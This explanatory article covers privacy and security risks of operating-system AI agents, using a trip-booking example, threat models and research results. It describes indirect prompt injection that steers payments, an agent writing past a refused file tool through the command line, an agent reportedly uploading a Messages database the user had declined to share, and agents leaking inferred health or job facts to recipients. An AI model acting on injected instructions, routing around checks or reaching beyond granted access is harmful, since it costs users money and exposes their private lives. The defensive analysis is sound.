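# Privacy and security risks of operating-system AI agents with access to files, browsing history and screen content

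## What an operating-system agent can see and do

An operating-system agent is an AI system that reads from many of the apps on a phone or computer and acts in them for its user. Some come with the operating system, as Siri AI does on Apple's 2026 systems. Others are programs that people install themselves and give similar access. Each combines a large language model, usually one that handles images as well as text, with software that opens files, captures the screen, moves the pointer and types. The agent fetches its own material, plans a task across several apps and carries it out, whereas a chatbot works from what a person pastes into it.

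For years, voice assistants did a little of what operating-system agents now do. Siri could already read and send text messages on the iPhone 4S (Heer, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, 2026). The newer systems differ mainly in how much they can take in and how many steps they can carry out in sequence. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, describes an agent by its environment (a desktop, a phone, a website), its observation space and its action space. The observation space is everything the agent can learn about the state of the system and what the user is doing, through images of the screen, text descriptions of it or the code of a web page. The action space is everything the agent can do, from clicks and keystrokes to calls on outside services. To choose its actions, the model has to plan by splitting a goal into smaller tasks and revising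 them as results come in. It also has to ground the plan by translating a step such as "press Pay" into a specific point on the screen.

An agent's privacy and security risks overlap because it can disclose what it observes through its actions. For example, an agent that can read one message and send another can copy the contents of the first into the second.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an operating-system agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference in Lyon next month and tell a friend, Marta, the arrival time. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists similar tasks, booking tickets and sending emails, among the jobs for its agent, Copilot Actions.

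An agent that checks a user's calendar for conference dates will often also see everything else in those weeks, including a clinic appointment and the names of the people in each meeting. The user gave it calendar access once, perhaps months earlier and for some other purpose. Afterwards, the agent may keep a note in a memory file that the user is away from the 12th to the 14th, or a conclusion that nobody ever wrote down, such as that the user is having treatment. Chung and Badhe (2026), two Google employees who propose a method for auditing such features, point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that permission to open the calendar does not necessarily limit whether the assistant combines an event with email, stores an inferred fact, or includes that fact in a later message.

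The agent then searches the user's mail for the organiser's invitation, the hotel's discount code and a railway loyalty number, using either a link to the mail account or the mail files on the disk. Copies of the messages it found, extracts from them and a log of the search may remain. Mail also contains text written by other people, including strangers, and the model takes in that text alongside the user's request. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, and warns that it can lead to stolen data or installed malware.

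If a user who has been comparing hotels refers to "the one I was looking at", the agent needs to see the screen to know which hotel they mean, so it takes a screenshot. On a Mac, this requires the screen-recording permission. The screenshot shows the hotel page and anything else on display at that moment, such as a chat notification or part of a work spreadsheet. The screenshot and any text that software extracts from it may be kept.

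To pay, the agent opens the user's browser, which is still logged in to the bank. At the last login, the bank's site gave the browser a session token, a short piece of data that stands in for the password until it expires. The bank treats whoever controls that browser as the customer, so the agent needs no further permission from the operating system to see the balance and recent payments, or to spend money. The bank may ask for a code from the user's phone, and the agent's maker may require approval, though Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. The payment leaves entries in the browsing history, a receipt in the Downloads folder and perhaps a screen capture of the account page, and the session stays open.

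Some designs don't give the agent this kind of access to the user's browser. In Microsoft's preview, the agent works under its own Windows account, so it would presumably have to sign in to the bank separately.

Finally, the agent messages Marta. It reads her contact card and probably the recent conversation, and it uses a permission to act in the messaging app. The message, with any calendar or mail details the model included, is now on Marta's phone, where the user can't reliably delete it.

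Stored context is what an agent keeps between tasks: screen captures, indexes, summaries, memory files, logs and access tokens. Much of it is derived data, which is information produced from the originals, such as extracted text, inferred facts and embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that software can search for it. Chung and Badhe treat derived data as private in its own right, since a summary of a medical letter can disclose about as much as the letter. Stored context also interests thieves who use infostealers, malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from a device and sends them to an attacker. An agent's store may hold in one place material that an infostealer would otherwise have to collect app by app.

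### The ordinary protections, and how an agent crosses them

Phones and computers have several layers of protection that keep any one program or person from reading everything. An agent is useful largely because the user allows it past these protections.

The oldest layer is the user account. Each person on a shared computer has their own files, and the system checks every attempt to open one against that file's permissions. This protects users from one another, but it does much less to separate programs, because a program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it. An agent that runs as the user can open any file the user can, unless something else stops it.

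The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* describes two further layers that limit access on a Mac. The first, the app sandbox, limits which files an app can reach. The developer sets those limits in the app's signature and the user can't change them, but they apply only to apps that run in the sandbox, and many Mac apps don't. The second is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which produces the prompts asking whether an app may use, for example, the Documents folder. Apple introduced its current form in 2018. In macOS 26 it covers the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive and other cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. These prompts control whether an app may access a location, but not what it then does with the contents or what other data it combines them with, which are the concerns an agent raises.

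Full Disk Access overrides most of these prompts. Once a user grants it to an app in the Mac's privacy settings, the app can read most protected data without asking again. In an October 2026 notice to developers, reproduced by Heer, Apple says that Full Disk Access "largely sidesteps" the usual controls so that backup apps can work, and that it can expose files, mail, messages and browsing history. But The Eclectic Light Company notes that it can't override file permissions, so the app shouldn't be able to read another person's private files on the same Mac.

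In practice, people grant Full Disk Access freely. The Eclectic Light Company suggests adding an app to the list as the simplest first response when folder access causes trouble, and advises users to check the list periodically for apps that no longer need it. Heer has granted it to disk utilities, a design program and Terminal, the Mac's command-line window. TCC traces each request back to a responsible app, and commands that run in Terminal get Terminal's privacy settings. It seems, therefore, that an agent a user starts from a command line would inherit whatever access that user once gave Terminal, without the user seeing a prompt about the agent.

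This access conflicts with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. To book the Lyon trip, the agent needs three days of calendar entries and a handful of emails, but permissions come in larger units and last longer than the task.

Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading a page from another, so a hotel's site can't read the user's bank page. This rule applies only to websites. An agent that views or controls the browser window can see every open site, as the user can.

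End-to-end encryption is the protection people most often expect to hold. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the network and the company that runs the service cannot read it. But the recipient's device has to decrypt the message to display it, and anything that captures the screen then captures plain text. Encryption still protects messages in transit, so the Chaos Communication Congress talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, which draws on an analysis by the makers of the encrypted messenger Signal, goes too far in concluding that system-level capture makes it "effectively useless". The talk is right about the device itself and about the difficulty for app developers. To keep its windows out of screen captures, Signal resorted to a copy-protection feature built to stop people recording films. Careful users cannot fix the problem alone either, because the people they message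 may also have agents.

### Four kinds of access

Product names are a poor guide to what an agent can reach, because one name often covers several quite different arrangements.

The simplest kind of access is to folders. The user chooses which folders the agent can read and, often, write to. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview builds, the user can choose whether each agent always has access, must ask every time, or never has access, but the choice applies to all six folders together. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the machine can open. Users can easily underestimate how much folder access exposes, since many people keep sensitive files such as a scanned passport in Downloads.

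An app connector is a bridge that a developer builds between an app or service and the agent, so that the agent can request next week's events, for example, without searching through files. Microsoft builds its connectors on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Petri's *Microsoft Announces New Copilot and Agentic AI Experiences for Windows 11* describes the typical uses, in which Copilot finds a document, contact or calendar event after the user has connected an account. A connector can limit what the agent has access to, depending on how the developer builds it, and it gives the system a definite point at which to record or refuse a request. But it may also give the agent access to an online account, including years of mail that were never on the device.

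An agent that can read the screen, click and type can use an app without its developer's cooperation. It sees the same screen image a person would and presses the same buttons, which is how it gets into the bank in the Lyon example. It sees only what is open at any moment, but it can open more. Unless the system gives the agent its own identity, its clicks may look just like the user's to the app.

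Continuous screen history software captures the screen repeatedly, whether or not the user has given an agent a task, and turns the captures into a searchable record. Microsoft's Recall is the best-known example. While access to a folder gives an agent only the files currently in it, a screen history can contain a page the user closed last month or a message that both parties have since deleted.

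The four categories can overlap. On a Mac, the Messages database and browsing history are files, so Full Disk Access can expose them along with ordinary folders, giving an agent the same data as several connectors that the user never approved. Chung and Badhe instead separate five types of feature, including models that run on the device and requests that go to a private cloud, and they insist that a good result for one type can't carry over to another in the same product. For instance, a maker's assurance that the model runs locally tells the user where the computing happens, but the model may still have access to the whole mailbox.

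### What was available in late 2026

The Windows consumer agent that clicks and types first appeared as a preview, and its successor had been announced but not released as of October 2026. Microsoft began giving Copilot Actions for local files to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions, on 17 November 2025, according to its *Copilot on Windows* (2025). The setting that enables it is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every account on the machine. Microsoft last revised its description of these settings in December 2025, so newer builds may differ.

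In a blog post of 7 October 2026, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft declared its containers for agents generally available and wrote that Copilot "will be able to" use local context and take action with the user's permission. Those Copilot features had not yet shipped. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, reports that Microsoft promised them "in the coming months". In *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (2026), Millward reports that Autopilot, the part of Copilot meant for autonomous work, was due to enter private preview at the end of September. Agents that operate a computer had already become generally available to businesses in May 2026 through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, according to a notice on its *Copilot Cowork* page. Recall is a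 separate, optional feature of the PCs that Microsoft brands Copilot+.

Apple had released more to the general public, though under a beta label. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June with "onscreen awareness and personal context understanding", and shipped it with macOS 27 and iOS 27 on 14 September. Users have to request it in Settings and join a waiting list, according to MacSouverain's *Siri AI lit tes apps, les réglages pour le brider* (2026), a French guide to the settings. Once enabled, Siri AI draws on Messages, Mail, Calendar, Notes, Reminders and Photos, and reads the screen when the user asks it to. Apple names Messages, Music and Reminders among the apps in which it can act. People in the European Union could not get it on iPhones and iPads at release, which Apple blames on the bloc's Digital Markets Act on its *macOS 27* page.

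Users can choose whether to turn on Siri AI, but much of its access is then on by default. MacSouverain, citing Klosowski's (2026) Electronic Frontier Foundation guide, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, explains that the developer first decides whether an app indexes its content for search, and that Siri AI can read any content that is indexed. On an iPhone, the user can then block Siri AI's access to individual apps. MacSouverain found no documented setting that does the same on the Mac, but Heer writes that macOS 27 users must exclude the apps they want to keep from Siri, which implies that they can. The two may be referring to different settings. MacSouverain also warns that the iPhone's "app access" control governs learning and suggestions, and does not stop Siri AI from reading an app's content.

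Users choose separately whether to share data with Apple for training. The setup screen asks whether they want to share audio and text, and Apple now trains its underlying models on what they share, according to reports that Tsai gathers in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (2026). One commenter quoted there complains that iOS 27 no longer has a single switch for all of Apple's AI features, though Apple documents ways to turn off Siri AI and other features on the Mac.

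Android is harder to classify. Its documented foundation is AICore, a system service that lets apps use Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model. AICore is only a component, and an app that uses it to shorten a note is not an operating-system agent. Magic Cue, which brings up information from a person's other apps on Google's Pixel phones, is closer to one, and the Congress speakers mention it alongside Recall. Chung and Badhe audited AICore and excluded complete assistants, so their findings provide little evidence about a Google assistant that reads and acts across apps.

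User-installed agents have no common default level of access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can access whatever its owner's account and connected services allow, so two installations can differ greatly. An agent's access can be unclear even when a large company makes the software, as with Meta's Muse. The journalist Jason Aten reported in *Inc.* that Muse had read and uploaded his Mac's Messages database, although he had declined to connect Messages. Meta replied that this requires both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten said he later found the connector switched on. Heer, who describes the dispute, finds Aten's sequence of events unclear, and the developer Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce it, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. In the same weeks, Apple announced that it would require "very explicit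 user action" before an app gets that permission, as Voorhees reports in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (2026).

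## List what needs protecting, and from whom

Whether to let an agent book the Lyon trip depends on what the user could lose and who could cause the loss. A threat model records both in writing. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the usual order: what must be protected (the assets), who can attack it (the adversaries), and where trust assumptions change. Chung and Badhe also fix the task and software version at the start, and state what the model leaves out.

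Designers often skip this step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six defined no threat model, so readers can't tell whom those systems' permissions are meant to stop.

### Fix the task and the version

Chung and Badhe assess one "feature boundary" at a time, meaning a single capability or workflow together with everything it reads, stores, calls and sends, and the updates it depends on. The evaluator first records the task, version, account, region and settings. This method can assess a task such as "Find the conference dates, book a train and a hotel, pay, and tell Marta the arrival time" on a named version with named settings, but "Is Siri AI safe?" is too broad.

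The version matters because the answer can change within weeks. For example, Apple added the Excluded Apps setting only in iOS 27.2, whose release notes it published on 26 October, six weeks after Siri AI reached iPhones. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) welcomed the setting as something the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026), citing the foundation, reports that Siri AI also stops reading excluded apps on the screen. A threat model written in early October for an iPhone banking app was therefore out of date by the end of the month. Region matters too, because Siri AI is not available on iPhones and iPads in mainland China or the European Union.

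Evaluators may not know whether data can take a particular route. For example, a cloud backup might copy the agent's memory file. Chung and Badhe would have the evaluator remove that route from the list only with evidence that it is absent. If the backup exists but belongs to another product, that product needs its own assessment, and nobody can say the whole workflow is safe until that is done. If nobody knows whether the backup exists, the route stays on the list as undetermined.

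### Count derived data and authority as assets

The obvious assets are the original calendar, mail, files and bank page. Chung and Badhe's list also includes data, much of it created only after the agent begins the task, such as prompts, retrieved snippets, embeddings, summaries, inferred facts, lasting memories, drafts, logs, and the details that the agent passes to other apps and services.

Derived data needs protecting partly because it can disclose about as much as its source, as the summary of a medical letter can. This is true even of embeddings. Chung and Badhe cite a 2023 study titled *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*. Derived data can also outlast its source. In one of their examples, a single meeting note produces a snippet, an embedding, a summary, an inferred fact about a member of staff, a cached copy and log entries, all of which can remain after the note is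 deleted. The copies may also be stored somewhere with weaker protection than the original had.

Inferred facts are also difficult to protect because they have no original record. No permission covered the conclusion that the user in the Lyon example is having treatment, and the user may not know that this conclusion exists. It may also be false, but it could still harm the user if their employer read it.

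An agent also has authority to act for the user, which an adversary can misuse without reading any of the user's data. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which concerns company systems, lists assets that include the channels an agent can use to send things out, irreversible financial actions, and the audit trail. On the Lyon trip, these are the ability to message people as the user, the logged-in bank session, and the record of what the agent did. Without a reliable record, the user may be unable to show the bank that a payment was the agent's mistake.

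### Sort adversaries by what they can already reach

Chung and Badhe define seven access classes, which are categories of adversary defined by what that adversary can already reach.

A content author (A0) can only write something that the agent will read, such as a hotel's web page or a calendar invitation. An app (A1) runs on the device with ordinary permissions. It may not be able to open the user's mail, but it might get the agent to do so. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds someone's authority and uses it for somebody else. A tool recipient (A2) is whoever receives what the agent sends, such as the hotel, the messaging service or Marta. Even recipients who aren't hostile can be a risk, because the agent may send them too much.

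A co-user (A3) is another person who uses the same device. Chung and Badhe require the evaluator to specify whether that person has a separate account or shares an unlocked session, because the two can see very different things. Administrators, repair technicians and forensic examiners form the next class (A4). For them, the evaluator must specify the means of access, such as management software, a backup or a diagnostic export, because someone with authority to manage a laptop cannot necessarily read its contents. A cloud or telemetry operator (A5) sees the data that the device sends out for processing or reporting.

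The last class (A6) is malware without root access (full control of the system). It includes same-user malware, which runs with the signed-in user's ordinary rights. Chung and Badhe assume that such malware doesn't have the keys to protected stores or the passwords of other accounts.

A protection that stops one of these adversaries may not stop a stronger one, because protections depend on what a particular adversary lacks. File permissions keep a flatmate with a separate account out of the agent's memory file, but they don't stop malware running under the user's own account. Disk encryption may stop a repair technician who has a switched-off laptop and no password, but once the user signs in, the system decrypts files for any program allowed to open them.

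The numbers are also not a ranking. A content author has no access to the device but might get the agent to make a payment. A partner at an unlocked laptop needs no technical skill to read what some malware could not. One person can belong to several classes, as when an abusive partner installs spyware. Chung and Badhe note that abuse survivors, workers on managed devices, and journalists, clinicians or lawyers who may face compelled access all need different assumptions about co-users and administrators.

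The seven classes leave out mistakes the agent makes when nobody is attacking it. Most of the threat models that Michael and Roesner found cover such mistakes by treating the agent as well-meaning but fallible. A user's list should include these mistakes too.

### Mark where data or authority crosses a boundary

An adversary's path to an asset usually crosses a boundary between things that deserve different degrees of trust. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) identifies three recurring boundaries, which separate the user's request from what the agent reads along the way, trusted channels from outside tools, and memory for one task from memory that lasts. Chung and Badhe divide the path more finely, into five control points where a system could check what passes.

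The first control point (C1) governs which sources the agent can use, such as three days of the calendar instead of all of it. The second (C2) governs what the model reads for this task. Here the system could remove the clinic appointment and label the hotel's email as written by a stranger. The third (C3) covers the model, its searches and its memory, including whether the system keeps a note after the booking that the user is away from the 12th to the 14th. The fourth (C4) governs everything that goes out: the payment, the message to Marta and any request the device forwards to a cloud model. The fifth (C5) covers what can change afterwards through updates, debugging, administrators' policies and the maker's remote switches for turning on features.

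The framework also names six ways in which privacy can fail along this route:

| Failure | What it means | On the Lyon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | An app or assistant reaches sources outside the task's authority | The agent searches ten years of mail for one discount code |
| Context assembly and collapse | Material from one part of life shapes another | The clinic appointment influences which hotel the agent picks |
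| Inference amplification | The system produces a sensitive fact that no source stated | The agent concludes that the user is having treatment |
| Persistence and secondary use | Data stays available after its original task | The conclusion resurfaces months later in a work email |
| Actionable disclosure | The agent acts on material that the task did not cover | The message to Marta mentions the clinic |
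| Governance drift | Sources, retention, routing or authority change after review | An update lets the agent read an app that it previously could not |

All of these failures can happen without an attacker, though an attacker can exploit several of them. Indirect prompt injection passes through the first four control points, so a filter at any one of them is unlikely to be enough. Access by co-users and administrators involves the first, third and fifth. Asking the user to confirm each outgoing message is a control at the fourth point, so it does not stop a partner from opening the memory file.

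Data that crosses a boundary often reaches more than one party. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, whereas sending an email reveals its contents to both the mail company and the recipient. Disclosure can also be indirect. In their example, an agent checks a user in for a flight and later, in a separate task, emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number the user gave the airline, and a user who approves sending it might not realize that.

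### Borrow from operating-system security

Control points show where a check should go, but enforcing the check requires a separate mechanism. Operating systems have had such mechanisms for decades, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying them to agents. An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory. To open a file or use the network, the process normally has to send a request to the kernel, the system's privileged core, which can refuse it regardless of what the program was written to do.

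The proposal treats the language model as an untrusted user and the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's choices, as the kernel. Tools correspond to requests to the kernel, and the model's context, the text it is currently working from, corresponds to memory. The main benefit is that security no longer depends on the model behaving well. An operating system has to protect its core even when a user falls for a phishing email, and an agent's runtime should likewise stay secure when someone has fooled the model. The design would therefore give each tool only the data it needs, deny a weather add-on access to mail, and prevent the agent from rewriting its own logs.

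Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents, including OpenClaw, against 16 attacks. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply an add-on, and the agents mostly ran with default settings. No agent withstood every attack. Sandboxes stopped most of the attacks they were designed for, but small mistakes left gaps. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers. The results support using old defences in agents that people install themselves, but the researchers did not test Siri AI or Copilot.

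The analogy fails at the model's input. Computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers once exploited this by inserting data that the processor ran as a program. Data Execution Prevention counters this by marking areas of memory as either writable or executable. The hardware enforces the mark, so the processor won't run what arrived as data. But a model reads the user's request, the hotel's web page and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and current models can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Labels in the text don't solve the problem, since the model has to interpret them too. Pirch and colleagues conclude that defences against prompt injection are useful but aren't an enforced boundary. They recommend tracking where each piece of data came from and checking the agent's actions outside the model.

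*Ring-0 by Default*, a later paper by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), compares agents with operating systems in more detail. The researchers looked for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in current agents, mainly coding agents. Only 11 carried over with essentially the same behaviour, and 65 were missing. These counts are at best a rough guide to risk, because a missing debugger counts the same as a missing privilege boundary, and most of the verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms on three products and changed their verdicts on two of those mechanisms. In one experiment, an agent's file tool refused to write to a protected place, but the agent could write there through the command line, which shows why the location of a check matters.

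Li and colleagues also explain why a rule in the prompt, such as "never open the banking folder", cannot enforce anything. By a long-established standard, an access check must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering, and simple enough to verify. A prompt rule fails all three tests because the model may not follow it, injected text may override it, and nobody can verify how the model will respond. They also list five problems for which no operating-system defence transfers directly. Agents write their own audit logs, trust whatever saved session they reload, have no trusted clock, receive error messages as ordinary text that can influence them, and consume tokens, which cost money.

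Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, observe that people authorise tasks, while operating systems grant access to general resources such as files and network connections. Even a perfect kernel for agents could therefore permit something the user did not want. On the Lyon trip, the agent is allowed to read the calendar and to message Marta, so a system that checks each step separately will let it tell her about the clinic. They propose making the agent declare in advance what a task needs and giving it access to nothing else. The design assumes that these declarations and the policies behind them come from a trustworthy source. A company might have staff to write them, but at home they would probably come from the user or the maker's defaults.

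### Decide how far to trust the provider

Every threat model has to assume that some parts of the system are secure. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a defence for agents that operate a screen, assumes that the operating system, the browser and the model's parameters are uncompromised, but it does not assume that the model decides correctly. *AgentKernel* (2026) excludes physical attacks, a compromised kernel, and side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) excludes flaws in the host operating system and break-ins at the model provider. Chung and Badhe exclude root compromise, hardware side channels, and a provider that deliberately forges evidence or takes everyone's data.

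A designer has good reason to leave a compromised kernel out of the threat model. Whoever controls the kernel can read the device's memory and disable its checks, so no setting in the agent would help. But leaving this attack out doesn't make it unlikely. A lawyer who expects an opponent to get full control of her phone can't rely on any result that assumes the operating system is uncompromised, and would do better to keep sensitive files off the phone.

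Excluding a hostile provider is more contentious. Chung and Badhe treat the platform provider, the company behind the operating system, as "semi-trusted". They trust its components to enforce access rules and deliver updates, but they treat its defaults, documentation, data routing and later changes as claims to check. They assume the provider won't set out to take everyone's data, but may set broad defaults, keep data carelessly or suffer a break-in. Their employer, Google, is such a provider, though they used only public evidence.

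Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, sees the provider's own agent as a main threat. Signal's promise of privacy rests on code and encryption that outsiders can examine. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) argues that an agent in the operating system undoes that promise by capturing messages on the screen and passing them to a database or server that Signal does not control. Because Apple, Google and Microsoft make the three major consumer systems, they set the conditions for every other app. In their Chaos Communication Congress talk, Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari describe the operating system as changing from a fairly neutral manager of resources to infrastructure that its makers control.

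One possible protection is confidential computing, which processes requests on servers built so that even their operator should be unable to read the data. Whittaker argues that the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee.

The two positions overlap. Whittaker doesn't accuse Apple or Google of secretly stealing messages, and she writes that both are discussing the problem with Signal. She complains that documentation is poor and that developers have no simple way to keep an agent out of their apps, and the label "semi-trusted" covers failures of this kind. The two positions differ on what to do when outsiders can't check a provider's claims. Chung and Badhe mark such claims as undetermined, while Signal blocks the agents' access. Signal's developers spent months on forensic work to learn how the agents read app data, which suggests that much of what a careful user would want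 to know is still undetermined.

The operating system's provider belongs on the list of adversaries, even for users who are confident that it is honest. It could always have read everything on the device, but until recently it would have needed a hostile update to read a Signal conversation. Reading the screen is now an ordinary feature. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Google and Apple both released it within the past year. A changed default or a new route to the cloud could now be enough to expose the same conversation, without anyone intending harm.

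Only one of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed treats the agent's provider or platform as an adversary. Stanley and colleagues designed their system, GAAP, to protect private data even if the model, its supplier or the user's prompt cannot be trusted. GAAP tracks private data and blocks any disclosure through the agent's tools that the user has not approved, but it does not guarantee that the agent will otherwise act correctly. Since it runs on the user's machine alongside the agent's software, it presumably still depends on the operating system. Users therefore have to decide separately whether to trust the model's supplier and the operating system's maker.

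### The Lyon trip as a threat table

The table applies these steps to an agent that can access the user's calendar, mail, screen and browser, keeps a memory file, and sends some requests to a cloud model. It assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel and that the provider is not deliberately hostile.

| Asset | Adversary | Path | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power to pay from the logged-in bank session | Author of a web page or email (A0) | Indirect prompt injection changes what the agent buys or whom it pays | Lost money |
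| Mail and appointments unrelated to the trip | Another app on the device (A1) | The app gets the agent to fetch what the app may not read | The app's maker learns about the user's health and contacts |
| The inferred fact that the user is having treatment | Marta, as recipient (A2) | The agent adds a reason for the travel times to its message | A disclosure that the user can't take back |
| Identity details in the hotel's confirmation | Marta and the message service (A2) | The agent forwards the whole confirmation instead of the arrival time | Copies of the details outside the user's control |
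| The note of when the user is away | Partner at the unlocked laptop (A3) | The partner opens the agent's history or memory file | Someone learns where the user will be, and when |
| The work spreadsheet in a screenshot | Repair technician (A4) | The technician copies the disk or a backup | A leak of the employer's confidential figures |
| Prompts and screenshots | Operator of the cloud model (A5) | The agent sends a request off the device, and the operator keeps a log | Staff or intruders can read the material |
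| Access tokens, search index and memory file | Same-user malware (A6) | An infostealer copies whatever the user's account can open | Stolen accounts and a detailed record of the user's life |
| The user's limits on what the agent reads | Platform provider | An update broadens a default | The agent reads material that the user meant to withhold |
| A correct booking | Nobody | The model misreads a date | A non-refundable room in the wrong week |

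A user who lives alone might drop the partner from this table, whereas one with an employer's laptop would add the company's administrator, probably near the top. Users can rank the other rows by how little each adversary needs and whether the harm can be undone. Whoever writes a web page needs only for the agent to read it, which makes the first row urgent even though a bank may refund the money. Marta is a friend and means no harm, but the user can't make her forget what the agent told her.

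## Work out what combined data reveals and where it goes

An agent that reads a bank statement, a calendar and a contact list can infer something that none of them states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant payment, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list identifies the other guest, and a log of legal queries shows a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent concludes that the user had a job interview with a competitor's recruiter and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to open every record.

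Qiao and colleagues define the risk as arising when a conclusion is sensitive, no single source is enough to support it, and the sources together make it probable beyond a set threshold. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, because unclassified fragments can add up to a classified fact. Privacy researchers have used the same principle to identify people in an anonymised set of film ratings by comparing it with public databases. In those cases somebody had to collect the fragments on purpose, whereas an agent collects them during ordinary tasks.

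Even a small errand, such as the Lyon trip, combines data from many sources. In an interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Signal's Meredith Whittaker warns that such combined data attracts thieves. Combining data also worries companies such as Spotify, which guard their customers' listening data from competitors.

Qiao and colleagues built 300 test cases to measure how readily models combine such material. On average, six models leaked the sensitive conclusion in 62% of the cases. The researchers also treat it as a leak when an agent works out the conclusion without stating it, because the conclusion can stay in logs that other software reads. Better reasoning tended to increase leakage. However, the researchers started each case from a sensitive conclusion and worked backwards to the clues, so every case contained them. Ordinary tasks may contain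 such clues far less often.

### How weak clues add up

Bayes' rule shows why several unremarkable records can be so revealing together. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each record has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the record is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

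Suppose 2% of people like the user in the Lyon example are being treated for a serious illness, so the starting odds are 1 to 49. The agent finds a recurring two-hour block in the calendar (likelihood ratio 5), parking payments near a hospital (4) and an email from an insurer about a claim (6). These numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the observer knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
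| Nothing beyond the starting rate | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Calendar block only | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Parking payments only | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| Insurer's email only | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| All three, if independent | 120 to 49 | 71% |
| All three, if the parking adds nothing to the calendar | 30 to 49 | 38% |
| All three, if the calendar doubles the parking's ratio | 240 to 49 | 83% |

No single clue raises the probability above 11%, but together they make the illness more likely than not. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) proposes a way to train agents not to reveal private facts. It uses the same rule in logarithmic form, so the clues' contributions are added instead of multiplied.

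The 71% assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the user is ill, and often they aren't. Someone who visits a relative in hospital every Tuesday will have both the calendar block and the parking payments. The parking therefore adds little for an observer who has already seen the calendar. If it adds nothing, the probability falls to 38%. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If healthy people often have one of the two clues but almost never both, the pair is stronger evidence of illness than the separate ratios suggest. The rule still works as long as we calculate each new ratio given the clues already seen.

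Even at 71%, the conclusion would be wrong for nearly three in ten people with the same records. An agent that writes "the user is having treatment" in its memory file leaves out that uncertainty, and anyone who reads the file later can't recover it.

The person who receives a message can also combine its details to infer something sensitive about the sender. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a set of memories about a user, including three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine requests about hotels, transport and meals. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played a curious recipient and guessed what each reply revealed about its sender. The researchers measured how often it named the sensitive fact, then subtracted how often it named the same fact when the memories contained no such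 records.

When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash never stated the fact outright, and Sonnet-5.5 did so in 0.9% of cases. Yet the recipient's top three guesses included the fact in 25% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol and 16% for each of the other two. The rates were higher for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (27%) and Muse-Spark-1.3 (37%). A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact, so the rate for a single message would probably be lower.

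The leaks mostly came from the models trying to be helpful by requesting things the task did not require, such as a low-sodium meal or a fridge to keep medicine in. Asking whether the room has a fridge would have met the same need without mentioning medicine. A filter that searches for the word "diabetes" would miss these requests. Removing the name of the condition from the memories didn't help much either. The recipient's first guess based on GPT-6.1-Sol's replies was still right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before.

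### Judge each transfer by its setting

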